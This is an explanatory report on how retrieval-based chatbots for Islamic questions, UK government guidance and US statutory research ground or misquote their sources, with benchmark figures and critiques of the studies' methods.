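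A groundedness check would have caught this error, because text about reporting tips does not support a right to take them. But it would have missed the error about cloakroom attendants, which followed from the retrieved text. Operators therefore need to test for conclusions that go beyond the retrieved passages and for passages that leave out part of the rule.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the city had promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The ban on taking tips, however, is in state law. If none of those pages mentioned the ban, the chatbot could not have drawn it from its corpus. It could still have said that the page it found dealt with reporting, not with who may keep the money.

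A ban on all inference would be too strict, because texts rarely mention the exact situation that a user describes. Section 196-d doesn't discuss an owner who sends a manager to collect a fifth of the waiters' tips, but it forbids taking tips indirectly, so it forbids this too. A reasonable test is whether someone could accept everything in the passage and still consistently deny the conclusion. In the New York case, anyone could do that. Bekhouche and colleagues have a category for invalid inferences, and all errors of logic together made up only 1.1% of the errors they marked. But most of their questions asked for facts, so this is weak evidence of how often chatbots reason badly from rules.

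### How often answers about Islam misquote or omit their sources

The largest set of figures on misquotation comes from a competition that Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) describe in *IslamicEval 2025*. The organisers put 251 questions to six models and told them to cite verses and hadiths. This would have produced 1,506 answers, but one model left five questions unanswered. Experts in Islamic studies marked every quotation as correct or incorrect, checking hadiths against six authoritative collections.

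| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1,104 | 84.1% | 654 | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Fanar team's version), with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.0% | 467 | 63.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Fanar team's version) | 548 | 65.3% | 372 | 38.2% |
| Jais 13B | 151 | 41.7% | 83 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 6.9% | 55 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 4.8% | 564 | 0.5% |

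Every model did worse on hadiths than on verses. The organisers point out that the Qur'an is short and standardised, while the hadith collections are much larger and vary more in wording. All six models are small by current standards, so the figures don't show how the leading chatbots of 2026 would perform. Errors in diacritics, the small marks that show vowels in Arabic, counted as mistakes, so some of the "incorrect" quotations may have had the right words.

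Retrieval raised Gemma's share of correct verses from 65.3% to 82.0%, but the model also quoted three times as many verses. The calculated number of misquoted verses therefore rose from about 190 to about 294. Misquoted hadiths fell from about 230 to about 172. An operator who reported only percentages would miss that users were seeing more misquoted verses.

The competition then asked teams to build software that could find the quotations in an answer, judge whether they were correct and repair the wrong ones. Each part had a test set of 104 answers. The best team scored 90.06% at finding quotations, on a measure that penalizes both missed text and false alarms. The best team at judging them was right 89.82% of the time, compared with 70.00% for a program that marked every quotation as correct. The best repair score was 68.18%, only slightly above the 67.52% that a program would have scored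 by declaring every faulty quotation beyond repair.

Annotators marked about two-thirds of the faulty quotations in the test set as beyond repair because they could find no valid correction. The models had invented these quotations, which were not based on any genuine verse or hadith.

Mubarak and colleagues acknowledge that a single annotator marked each answer and that nobody judged whether the answer as a whole was accurate or relevant, so a model could have scored 100% by quoting genuine verses that had nothing to do with the question. A separate part of the competition tested relevance by asking systems to find passages that answered a question. The best of eight teams scored 0.335 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even specialists often disagreed about which passages contained a direct answer.

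*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, July 2026) found a different pattern in the chatbots that people ordinarily use. Participants in Australia and the United Kingdom questioned any chatbot they liked, and the study evaluated six systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Missing hadith numbers, unnamed scholars and vague phrases such as "the Prophet said" were common, but apparently invented citations were rare. On a five-point scale, the systems as a group scored about 4.4 for interpreting the Qur'an, 3.0 for explaining hadiths and 2.1 for Islamic law. ChatGPT had the highest score for fluency, 4.7, but only 3.0 for complete citations, so fluency was a poor guide to the quality of the references.

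The two studies are compatible because the 2026 chatbots were much stronger than the models in the competition, and many of the questions concerned subjects such as honesty, patience and charity, for which well-known verses and hadiths are easy to find. But there is little evidence that invention is rare. Akbar and colleagues wrote 50 questions in ten sets but based their conclusions on five sets, or 25 questions, and they describe the British answers in one of those five as apparently incomplete. They use words such as "common" and "rare" to describe how often each problem occurred, and give no counts.

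Incomplete citations also make fabrications harder to detect. If an answer says only "Reported in Sahih al-Bukhari", without a hadith number, a reader would have to search the whole collection to confirm that the hadith isn't there. Even the condensed edition used in IslamicEval has 2,254 hadiths. Graders should count an untraceable citation as a failure of citation precision, because otherwise a system could improve its score by being vague.

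Similar answers to the same question can also rest on better or worse sources. Akbar and colleagues submitted a question about the concept of faith in Islam from two phones and got broadly similar answers. One answer relied mainly on recognised educational sites and hadith collections, the other partly on social media and discussion forums. If the passages supported the claims in both cases, the answers would score the same for groundedness. To distinguish between them, an evaluator would first have to decide which texts count as authoritative.

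### Detecting an error and knowing the right answer

These problems would be less serious if software caught errors before users saw them. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to build such software, using the dataset of Bekhouche and colleagues. In the Islamic part, a system had to decide whether an answer contained an error and then choose the correct answer from six similar options. The final score was the average of the scores on the two steps, and a choice in the second step counted only if the system had also judged the original answer correctly. The organisers limited models to 13 billion weights and banned retrieval.

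The winning system has a model choose which of six options is true and which best matches the answer being judged. It accepts the answer if the model picks the same option both times and reports a hallucination if the picks differ. On 200 hidden test questions, the system scored 88.2% when it could see the options before judging the answer and 85.9% when it could not.

*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) reports a higher score, 0.912, for a system built for the same task. Ziani trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on 43,400 examples for detecting faulty answers and 15,100 for choosing correct ones, then evaluated it on 600 questions. The model scored 0.928 for detection, on a measure that gives equal weight to sound and faulty answers, and chose the right option 89.5% of the time. These results are probably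 too high, because the training material included 600 questions from the same dataset, apparently the ones used for the evaluation. Ziani's scoring formula also gives credit for a correct option even if the system misjudged the original answer, while the competition's formula does not.

The mistakes that Ziani describes are more informative than the score. The system accepted an answer that credited a prayer to the prophet Hud, although the Qur'an gives it to Shu'ayb. The answer was fluent and on the right subject, and only the name was wrong. When asked in another case which of the Prophet's companions died last, the system correctly rejected the answer "Anas ibn Malik", then chose the option that named him.

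Such software is therefore poorly suited to correcting answers at present, as the IslamicEval results also suggest. A chatbot could use it to withhold a doubtful answer or send it to a scholar, but a replacement the software chose might repeat the error.

Some apparent errors are faults in the answer key. One question asked which verse makes fasting obligatory. The key gave Qur'an 2:183, which prescribes fasting for believers, and the model answered 2:185, which tells those present during Ramadan to fast that month. Ziani considers both defensible. Bekhouche and colleagues had tried to remove questions with more than one good answer but missed this one. A grader who compared the answer with a single approved reference would have marked 2:185 wrong, even though a grader who checked whether the verse supported the claim would have accepted it.

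## Grounding answers in retrieved texts

With retrieval-augmented generation, an operator can change a chatbot's answer by updating a page in the corpus, without retraining the model. But the search may miss the right passage, and the model may misreport a passage the search finds.

GOV.UK Chat is a useful example because its developers have published much of its design. The Government Digital Service describes the components in *DSIT*, an official transparency record from October 2025, and explains the choices behind them in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

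### How GOV.UK Chat builds an answer

GDS excluded some types of document from the corpus in advance, because they were likely to contain personal data or because it considered them unsuitable for a chatbot. This left about 100,000 pages in October 2025, compared with the 80,000 that Trendall reported the following May. The software filters by metadata (information about a page, such as its document type), so it can exclude a whole category without reading each page. The chatbot can't retrieve a page from an excluded category, even if that page answers someone's question. Keeping the corpus current is easier, because the publishing system sends each new or amended page to the chatbot's search index.

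The software then splits the pages into about 700,000 chunks, or seven per page. GDS splits each page into coherent sections and keeps the headings with each chunk. Without its heading, a sentence such as "You must apply within three months" would not show which benefit it concerned. A bad split can also separate a rule from its exception. In New York's law on tips, the cloakroom exemption comes straight after the ban, so a split between those two sentences could give the model only the ban. Keeping the heading would not help, because both sentences share it.

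For the similarity search, an embedding model, in this case Amazon's Titan, turns each chunk and later the user's question into lists of numbers. A common way to compare two lists is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · c) ÷ (|q| × |c|)

Here q is the question's list and c is the chunk's. To calculate q · c, the software multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. |q| and |c| are the lists' geometric lengths. Take a question with the list (0.6, 0.8) and two chunks with the lists (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three lists have length 1, so the first chunk scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.6 + 0 = 0.6. Real lists are far longer, and Fanar-Sadiq's have 4,096 numbers. A high score means two texts deal with similar things, but one may not answer the other. A page about who cannot claim free childcare may therefore score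 as highly as the page about who can.

The software rejects questions that contain what looks like an email address, a phone number or a card number. A filter, which GDS calls a guardrail, also blocks inappropriate questions. In a step GDS calls question routing, the language model then sorts messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK content can answer, and chooses a response strategy from a fixed set. Routing helps users ask clearer questions, but a misclassified question can go unanswered. Someone who asks "Should I be getting Carer's Allowance?" may want the eligibility rules, but the router might withhold them if it treats the message as a request for advice.

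For questions that need guidance, the software retrieves the chunks closest in meaning to the question. This helps people who don't know the official terms, though GDS acknowledges that it still fails in some cases. The team has also experimented with hybrid search, which usually matches on both meaning and exact wording. Exact wording matters for something like a form number.

GDS then reorders the results using a weight for each document type. The engineers reviewed every type on the site and worked with content design specialists to choose weights that favour current and relevant material. Because the weights apply to whole document types, they will sometimes favour the wrong page. Reordering also cannot recover a chunk that the search missed.

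The model receives the selected chunks with their headings and page descriptions, along with instructions to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. According to the Government Digital Service record, the prompt also instructs it to ignore its training data. No model can do this fully, because it needs that training to understand English. *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (2026) lists several failures at this stage. A model may add information that the passages lack, miss evidence in the middle of a long set of passages, or follow its training where it conflicts with the text. If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and directs the user to the most relevant guidance. This is better than a guess, provided the user can see what is missing.

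Each answer comes with links to the pages it draws on. GDS reports that its prompting prevents invented links, but a real link can still accompany a claim that the page does not support. Before the user sees the answer, a second pass through a language model checks its language, tone and quality and looks for advice that the system should not give. These checks might not catch a false claim in suitable language, or notice that the answer omits an exception the search had missed.

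The chatbot's guardrails stopped all 508 attempts by users to trick it into inappropriate or harmful replies during two pilots, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). People who ask sincere questions face a different risk, because the chatbot may base a polite and plausible answer on the wrong retrieved passage.

### Searching once and searching repeatedly

In the design GDS describes, the software searches and then the model writes. GDS also plans to experiment with agentic AI. In agentic retrieval, the model decides what to look up, reads the results and can search again before answering. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches.

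The IslamicFaithQA benchmark has 3,810 items in Arabic and English, each with one short correct answer. The questions come from existing datasets, and GPT-4.1 rewrote them. GPT-4.1 also graded each model's answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and agreed with human graders on 79% of a sample of 200.

In the single-search version, software compared each question with all 6,236 verses of the Qur'an and gave the model the five most similar. In the agentic version, the model could search the whole Qur'an by meaning, search within one chapter, read a particular verse or look up information about a chapter. Before adding either kind of search, the researchers trained three of the four models further on Islamic questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two languages.

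| Model | Original | After extra training | With one search | With agentic retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.85 | 30.83 | 38.85 | 48.90 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 35.40 | 38.18 | 41.20 | not reported |
| ALLaM-7B | 37.75 | 39.55 | 40.76 | not reported |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.65 | no extra training | 51.50 | 57.30 |

Bhatia and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a small model, rose from 21.85% to 38.85% with retrieval. Nine of those 17 points came from the extra training, and retrieval itself added about eight. Agentic retrieval added another ten.

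The other models gained less from a single search, about three points for each Fanar model and one for ALLaM. They started with higher scores, and a model gains little from retrieved text on questions it can already answer correctly. The search was also weak. On a separate set of questions, it scored 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1 for finding relevant verses and ranking them highly, compared with 0.094 for word matching.

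Splitting the Qur'an into single verses also means that a search could return "So woe to those who pray" without the verse that qualifies it. With agentic retrieval, the model can at least look up the neighbouring verse.

In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked when the dawn prayer, Fajr, begins. After one search, it answered sunrise, which is when the time for Fajr ends. With agentic retrieval, it correctly answered "true dawn" and cited verse 2:187.

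The researchers also analysed 36 questions that the model got right only with agentic retrieval. With a single search, it had left 24 unanswered and answered 12 wrongly. The researchers conclude that agentic retrieval makes the model more reliable as well as more willing to answer. The 36 questions cannot show this, because they exclude any that the model got right with a single search but wrong with agentic retrieval. They are also a small sample, given that a gain of ten points on 3,810 questions is about 380 questions.

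Agentic retrieval is slower and processes more text. Qwen3-4B used an average of 1,520 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, instead of 502. It made six tool calls per question and took 3.45 seconds instead of 0.52. Public services can use far more tokens. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes an Islamic assistant of the same name that has handled over 140,000 conversations with agentic retrieval. A typical conversation uses about 100,000 tokens and costs roughly ten US cents. To limit cost and delay, the assistant allows at most ten tool calls per question, then makes the model write the best answer it can from what it has gathered.

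Repeated searching can also spread errors. *SoK* (2026), a review of agentic retrieval, points out that a false statement in the model's intermediate reasoning can shape its later searches.

The most serious limitation of the IslamicFaithQA experiment is that the models could search only the Qur'an. Inheritance law accounted for 26.4% of the questions, jurisprudence for 17.4% and the Prophet's life for 11.4%, and many such questions depend on hadiths, legal works or histories. The grader compared each answer with the approved one, not with the retrieved verses, so a model could answer from memory and still be marked correct. The results are therefore good evidence that retrieval makes answers correct more often, but weaker evidence that the models base those answers on the retrieved verses.

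### Sending each question to a suitable tool

Fanar-Sadiq sends some questions to tools that copy or calculate the answer. It can also search the Qur'an, hadith collections, legal texts and fatwas.

If a user asks for "2:275" or the last three verses of a chapter, a program works out the reference, checks that the verses exist and copies them from a database. It could get the reference wrong and return the wrong verse, but it can't return a made-up one. For questions such as how many verses a chapter has, a specially trained model translates the question into a database query. With five worked examples in its prompt, this model got all 62 test requests for verses right and 70 of 74 counting questions. Without the examples, it got only 57 of the counting questions right, so even when the database does the counting, the answer still depends on a model translating the question correctly.

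When a user asks for a legal ruling, the system searches more than 50,000 documents and retrieves up to 12 by default. Abbas and colleagues instruct the model to state the scope of the ruling, separate the ruling from the evidence and tag claims with numbered sources. A program turns the tags into citations. If a ruling depends on the exact words of a verse, the model can call the lookup tool instead of writing the verse from memory. These steps make the evidence easier to trace, but the model still has to interpret it and compose the ruling.

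For money and similar assets, the zakat calculator works out the value of 85 grams of gold and of 595 grams of silver, and uses the lower value as the threshold. If gold cost $100 a gram and silver $1, the two values would be $8,500 and $595, so the threshold would be $595. Someone with $10,000 after debts would be over it and owe 2.5%, or $250.

The inheritance calculator first assigns fixed shares, then distributes anything left over to other heirs in a set order. Suppose a man leaves a wife, two daughters and both parents. The wife is due 1/8, the daughters 2/3 between them and each parent 1/6. These shares add up to 27/24, more than the whole estate, so the program reduces them in proportion. The wife then receives 3/27, the daughters 16/27 and each parent 4/27. Where the schools of law differ, the program gives their results side by side.

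Abbas and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether the calculator's results matched published fatwas, and 802 of 883 cases did. In a second run with a different method of extracting and judging the cases, 747 of 884 matched. The calculator always gives the same result for the same heirs, so the difference probably came from the extraction or the judging. The calculator's results also depend on a person or model listing the heirs correctly.

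The complete system scored well on open questions but much worse than Gemini 3 Pro on inheritance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Fanar-2-27B alone | Fanar-Sadiq | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| IslamicFaithQA | 48.2 | 65.4 | 56.6 |
| FatwaQA (open questions on law and finance) | 44.5 | 65.1 | 67.0 |
| QIAS 2025 (multiple-choice questions on inheritance) | 63.5 | 72.2 | 94.5 |

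Fanar-Sadiq did better than Gemini on IslamicFaithQA, but Fanar-Sadiq could use its documents and tools, while Abbas and colleagues gave Gemini and the other rival models no tools, retrieval or web search. We therefore can't tell which would do better if Gemini had the same tools.

They suggest that Fanar-Sadiq's inheritance result may come from calculating the right shares and then choosing the wrong option. This is plausible, but they call it only "likely" and give no count of such errors. The classifier may also send a question to the wrong tool, or the model may misread who the heirs are. Gemini doesn't need to pass information between tools, and its score suggests that it can work out most of these cases unaided. Fanar-Sadiq scored nine points higher than Fanar-2-27B, so its tools seem to help, but the model reading the question is still weaker than Gemini. To find which step causes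 the errors, researchers could give the calculator a correct list of heirs and have an ordinary program match its result to the options.

### Testing the claim that a restricted corpus prevents invention

Operators often present a restricted corpus as a safeguard against invention. Kadous and colleagues describe the principle behind Ansari as "the corpus is the boundary of assertion". They point out that as late as mid-2025 ChatGPT was telling users that washing the knees was a preferred part of ablution, the ritual washing before prayer. No Qur'anic verse, hadith or school of Islamic law mentions this practice. A system limited to authenticated texts would seem to have no source for such a claim.

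The argument needs five premises:

1. The corpus contains the text that answers the question.
2. The search finds that text, with any exceptions.
3. The model takes its answer only from the passages found.
4. The model's sentences say no more than those passages support.
5. If the passages do not answer the question, the system declines or says what is missing.

If all five premises always held, the system could not invent anything. But if each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 77% of the time.

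Retrieval can greatly reduce errors when the right text is easy to find. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses 1,000 factual questions and a corpus with one web page for each. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 answered about 56% of the questions incorrectly. Three commercial retrieval products, running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered between 2% and 3% incorrectly. Religious and legal questions are usually harder because the answer may be spread over several texts that do not share the question's wording.

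For 18 of the questions, the web page turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers put each of these to each product three times, making 54 trials per product. CustomGPT.ai's product answered in 16.7% of trials, OpenAI's in 22.2% and Google's in 98.1%, although the researchers had told the OpenAI and Google products to use only the documents and had explained how to decline. Google's product was right in 33 of its 53 answers, and since none of those answers were in the corpus, the model must have drawn on its training or guessed. The researchers, Do Rosario and colleagues, work for CustomGPT.ai. Eighteen questions are too few to separate the two lowest rates, but the gap between those and Google's is far too large to be chance. A church or a public body should count even the 33 correct answers as failures to keep to the corpus, because the same behaviour could introduce teaching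 or advice that it never issued. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted them as successes.

Some models obey an instruction to use only the passages supplied, but then users get no answer when the search fails. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model under this instruction by supplying three true but irrelevant passages in each of 147 trials, and the model declined to answer every time. When ordinary retrieval failed to find Colin Kaepernick's team, the model replied that it had too little information, although it had correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without retrieval. Overall, it was about six percentage points more accurate without retrieval. Declining to answer is a drawback in a quiz, but it may be the right behaviour for a service that speaks for an institution, since the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

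A conflict between the text and the model's memory is a harder test. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took trivia questions that models could answer correctly unaided, then altered a passage to support a particular wrong answer. In one trial, they changed a passage supporting "Tomb Raider" to support "Uncharted". The model kept its original answer when told it could use prior knowledge, and switched when told to treat the documents as the primary source of truth.

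In most trials, the models did not switch to the altered answer. Under the stricter instructions, the seven commercial models, which included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, adopted it in about 20% to 25% of cases, depending on where it appeared in the text. Under the looser instructions, they adopted it in about 8% to 13%. Small open models adopted it more often, in roughly 34% to 43% of cases under the stricter instructions.

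Zhou and colleagues count each switch as an error, because the altered text was false. But switching is correct for a service whose operator decides what the correct text is. If a government changes a benefit rate and updates the page, the chatbot should give the new rate even though the model learned the old one. The experiment suggests that telling a model to trust the documents makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. It probably overstates the risk of getting the old rate, since other passages in the experiment may still have supported the original answer, whereas a new rate would normally appear consistently throughout a page.

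A model can draw the wrong conclusion from the right source. Holm, in *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, asked several chatbots whether Islamic law permits non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country to drink alcohol. ChatGPT and DeepSeek cited the same legal work, Ibn Qudamah's *al-Mughni*, but ChatGPT answered yes, under certain conditions, and DeepSeek answered no. At least one of them must have misrepresented the book or left out something important. Usul.ai, which retrieves texts from Islamic libraries, did best in Holm's comparison, scoring 8 points out of 9 against 2 to 6 for three general chatbots. But Holm asked only three questions and was the only person scoring the answers, so the comparison illustrates what retrieval can do without measuring how much it helps.

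Ansari tests the claim more fully, because its developers designed it around a restricted corpus. In their own trial during Ramadan, human raters found no hallucinations in its answers to 34 questions. Kadous and colleagues call this the most important number for their central claim, but accept that it is no guarantee. Even if the questions were a random sample, a system that hallucinated in 8% of its answers would have about a 6% chance of answering all 34 without a hallucination.

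A larger outside test gave a very different result. On 718 questions from IslamicLegalBench, which tests knowledge and reasoning across schools of Islamic law, Ansari hallucinated 21.4% of the time, compared with 21.3% for GPT-5 and 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ansari ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro at the time, and Kadous and colleagues give no score for that model without Ansari's retrieval. Retrieval may therefore have improved Gemini's score, but it did not make Ansari less prone to hallucination than leading general models. Ansari did challenge false premises much more often than GPT-5, at 96.1% compared with 82.4%.

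Ansari's design helps explain why a restricted corpus was not enough. The model chooses whether to search or answer directly. Its system prompt forbids it to attribute rulings to scholars without a source, but the model may not follow this instruction. It declined only 0.4% of the IslamicLegalBench questions, so it rarely stopped for lack of evidence. Many of the questions also required reasoning from several rules, which a search does not do even when it finds the rules.

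Newer models have less to gain from retrieval on well-known texts. In *IslamicMMLU*, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 97% to 100% of each type of multiple-choice question on the Qur'an without retrieval. Ansari led the benchmark's public leaderboard in May 2026 with 94.2% overall, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.8% and did better than Ansari on Islamic law. Retrieval can still help models quote verses, which is harder than recognising them among four options, and answer from texts published after their training. It also gives readers a reference to check. But as models learn more of the canon, they will more often answer correctly without using the retrieved passages, so operators will find it harder to notice when answers don't come from the corpus.

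The argument for a restricted corpus is strongest where software copies the quoted text instead of having the model write it. Fanar-Sadiq already does this with verses, and other operators could do the same with a paragraph of the Catechism or a section of a statute. The model would choose a passage by its reference number, and a program would insert the exact words. A reader could then trust the wording, but would still have to check whether the passage was the right one and whether the model had explained it correctly.

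## Finding every statute that applies

The restaurant owner's question about tips can be answered from two neighbouring sentences of New York law, but other legal questions depend on provisions scattered across a whole code. A system that finds most of those provisions can still give the wrong answer. In 1982 the US Department of Justice began counting federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers had only a rough guess of 3,000, as Surani, Gailmard and colleagues recount in *What Is the Law?* (2025). The US Code, which collects federal statutes, now contains about 33 million words.

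### Why statutes are hard to search

Drafters define a term once and then rely on it, so a provision often makes no sense alone. For example, one item in a federal law on development finance is a sentence fragment that begins "any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and goes on to mention moving agencies into "the Corporation". The opening words of the list, several lines earlier, require the President to send Congress a reorganisation plan covering each item, and a separate passage defines the Corporation. When Surani and colleagues looked up the item with a general-purpose retrieval system, it returned the item and its neighbours but not the opening words or the definition.

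A definition can also govern provisions whose wording is nothing like its own. Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms for all of Chapter 41. A similarity search for a rule elsewhere in the chapter may not return section 41.4, and the model may then give a defined word its everyday meaning.

Exceptions and expired rules also cause trouble. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In Utah, people who receive too much in benefits must repay the money regardless of fault. If the department's own mistake caused the overpayment, the department may not recover its legal fees, and a hasty reader could mistake this exception for a waiver of the debt. Vermont's code still contains a test for extended unemployment benefits that applied only to benefit years beginning between January 1988 and March 1993, and the next paragraph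 of the code contains the test that replaced it.

The hardest answer to support is that a state has no such law, because a researcher must rule out every provision that might count, whereas a single provision is enough to prove that a law exists.

### Testing three tools on unemployment law

Lawyers often need to know which of the fifty US states have a particular rule. The US Department of Labor publishes tables of this information for unemployment insurance every year, and a team of government lawyers spends more than six months compiling them. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Emaan Hariri and Daniel Ho, 2025) uses the tables to build LaborBench, a set of questions with the department's entries as the answer key.

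In March 2026 Afane and colleagues at Stanford published a test of three tools on LaborBench's 1,647 yes-or-no questions. The tools were the commercial AI survey tools in Westlaw and Lexis+, and STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, which also came from Stanford. The comparison was not independent, because Ho co-authored the benchmark, STARA and the test.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
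|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best standard retrieval system in the earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The paper's abstract gives 70% for standard retrieval instead of 66%, but both commercial tools did worse than standard retrieval on either figure.

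The two products made different kinds of errors, which their accuracy scores don't show. For every 100 laws that existed, Westlaw AI found 91 but also reported 91 that did not exist, so a lawyer using it would waste time checking false leads. Lexis+ AI reported only 13 nonexistent laws for every 100 real ones, but it found only 29 of the real ones, so a lawyer relying on it would miss most of the laws.

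The published rates also imply that "yes" was the right answer to about 42% of the questions. Someone who answered "no" every time would therefore have scored about 58%, the same as Westlaw AI.

Afane and colleagues conclude that Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI both did worse than a system that always answered "yes". They compare F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Westlaw AI scored 64% and Lexis+ AI 41%. The paper gives the always-yes system's score as 73% in one place and 67% in another, but if 42% of the right answers were "yes", it would be about 59%. The conclusion therefore holds for Lexis+ AI but probably not for Westlaw AI.

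States usually decide who qualifies for benefits by looking at wages over a standard period. One question that shows the pattern is whether a state also uses an alternative period for people who earned too little in the standard one. The Department of Labor listed 38 states that do. Westlaw AI answered "yes" for 49 states, including 37 of the 38. Lexis+ AI named 19 states, 15 of them on the list, and STARA named 37, of which 35 were on it.

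Many of Westlaw AI's mistakes came from citing provisions on related subjects. When the researchers asked which states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it cited laws on deducting child support. It also limits queries to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation they gave the other tools. They could not test some complex questions. A fuller query might have improved its score, but customers face the same limit.

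Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000 characters, so length was not a problem, but its answers changed with the number of states in the search. The researchers asked it 24 of the questions twice, once in a survey of all fifty states and once for three states at a time, and 12 answers changed. Accuracy rose from 66% to 83% with the smaller searches. So a user who asked about Nevada alone could get a different answer about Nevada from one who asked about the whole country.

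### How STARA searches a code

STARA has a model examine every provision that could be relevant, rather than the handful of passages that ordinary retrieval supplies. Software first adds the text needed to understand each provision.

The software first divides the code into its smallest numbered units and records where each belongs in the hierarchy of titles, chapters, sections and paragraphs. It then combines or splits these units into chunks of about 1,000 words. Surani and colleagues found that chunks under 100 words often lacked context and chunks over 2,000 words were too complex for the model to process reliably.

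The software then adds to each chunk its headings, the definitions of terms it uses, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and any later text that modifies it. It uses the hierarchy to work out which provisions a definition covers. For instance, it attaches the definitions in Section 41.4 of the San Francisco code to every provision in Chapter 41 that uses those terms. The model gets the fragment about cost savings along with the text that requires the President to report them to Congress and identifies the corporation involved.

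To run a search, a researcher describes what counts as a match and can supply examples. A model expands this into detailed criteria. A broad keyword filter usually removes plainly irrelevant provisions, but the researcher can switch it off. The model then compares each remaining provision with the criteria, accepts or rejects it, and writes an explanation with a citation.

Surani and colleagues measured the value of the added context by asking STARA to find every federal crime. With plain text and basic instructions, 58% of the provisions it reported were crimes. Better instructions raised this to 76%, adding the opening and closing words of lists raised it to 96%, and adding headings, definitions and cross-references raised it to 98%. Recall was above 98% throughout because provisions about punishment are easy to spot, but distinguishing crimes from civil penalties and disciplinary rules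 is harder.

The complete system found nearly every relevant statute but was much less reliable at describing what it found. It gave the offence, its severity and its penalty completely and correctly for 76% of a sample of 50 provisions, up from 28% without the added context.

STARA found 1,983 sections containing federal crimes, compared with 1,469 in the most complete earlier list. Westlaw's AI survey tool found 7% of the crimes on that list in the best of three attempts, and listed 121 provisions that are not in the US Code.

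Because it is so thorough, STARA needs about 3.3 hours to answer one question for all fifty states if it processes them one at a time, whereas both publishers advertise surveys that take minutes. STARA is still far quicker than a team of lawyers. In San Francisco, it searched the municipal code and 15,833 city resolutions in 20 minutes for less than a dollar of computing, and found all 111 known city commissions plus 33 that the city's list had missed. Surani and colleagues estimated that the same search would have taken a person at least eight hours.

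### When the government's answer key is wrong

LaborBench treats the Department of Labor's tables as correct. By that standard, STARA wrongly reported a law 181 times. Afane and colleagues compared each of these answers with the statute and found that in 135 cases STARA was right and the government's lawyers had missed the provision.

For California, the department listed financial hardship as the only ground for excusing someone from repaying benefits. The statute also allows the state to excuse repayment when it would be "against equity and good conscience" and when an employer induced or coerced the overpayment. The department also missed West Virginia's power to deduct food stamp debts and five states with laws or programmes that let people keep their benefits while starting a business. There were nine omissions across the 31 questions on Michigan.

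Such omissions matter outside the benchmark because lawyers and officials use the tables. They are easy to make because states describe the same idea in different words, and the relevant text may be in a definition or a cross-reference. The tables don't cite the statutes behind their entries, so a reader who doubts an entry has to repeat the search.

STARA cited the wrong state's law in two of its 46 remaining false reports and misread a provision in the other 44. Many of the 44 concerned expired rules, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years beginning before October 2000. Afane and colleagues point out that the questions did not specify whether expired provisions should count. But an answer based on that formula would be wrong for someone claiming benefits today.

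With the corrections, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. The commercial products made too many errors to re-check in the same way, so the researchers looked at only three questions. On those, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent false reports were correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI.

Only STARA has a corrected score, so the fair comparison is between its uncorrected 83% and the 58% and 64% scored by Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI. Applying the 135 corrections to the other two tools could not have closed the gap. Even if Westlaw AI had answered "yes" in all of those cases, its accuracy would have risen by only about eight points, to 66%. Lexis+ AI could have gained at most the same amount, and would have lost points wherever it had answered "no".

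The 92% probably overstates STARA's performance somewhat. Where STARA and the department both found no law, nobody checked again, so a provision that both missed would still count as a correct "no".

### Showing that no law exists

A wrong "no" is harder for a lawyer to catch than a wrong "yes", which comes with a citation to look up. In a set of 100 questions with the same mix as LaborBench, 42 would be about laws that exist. Lexis+ AI would wrongly answer "no" to about 30 of those and correctly answer "no" to about 52 of the other 58, so more than a third of its "no" answers would be wrong. For STARA, about one in ten would be wrong.

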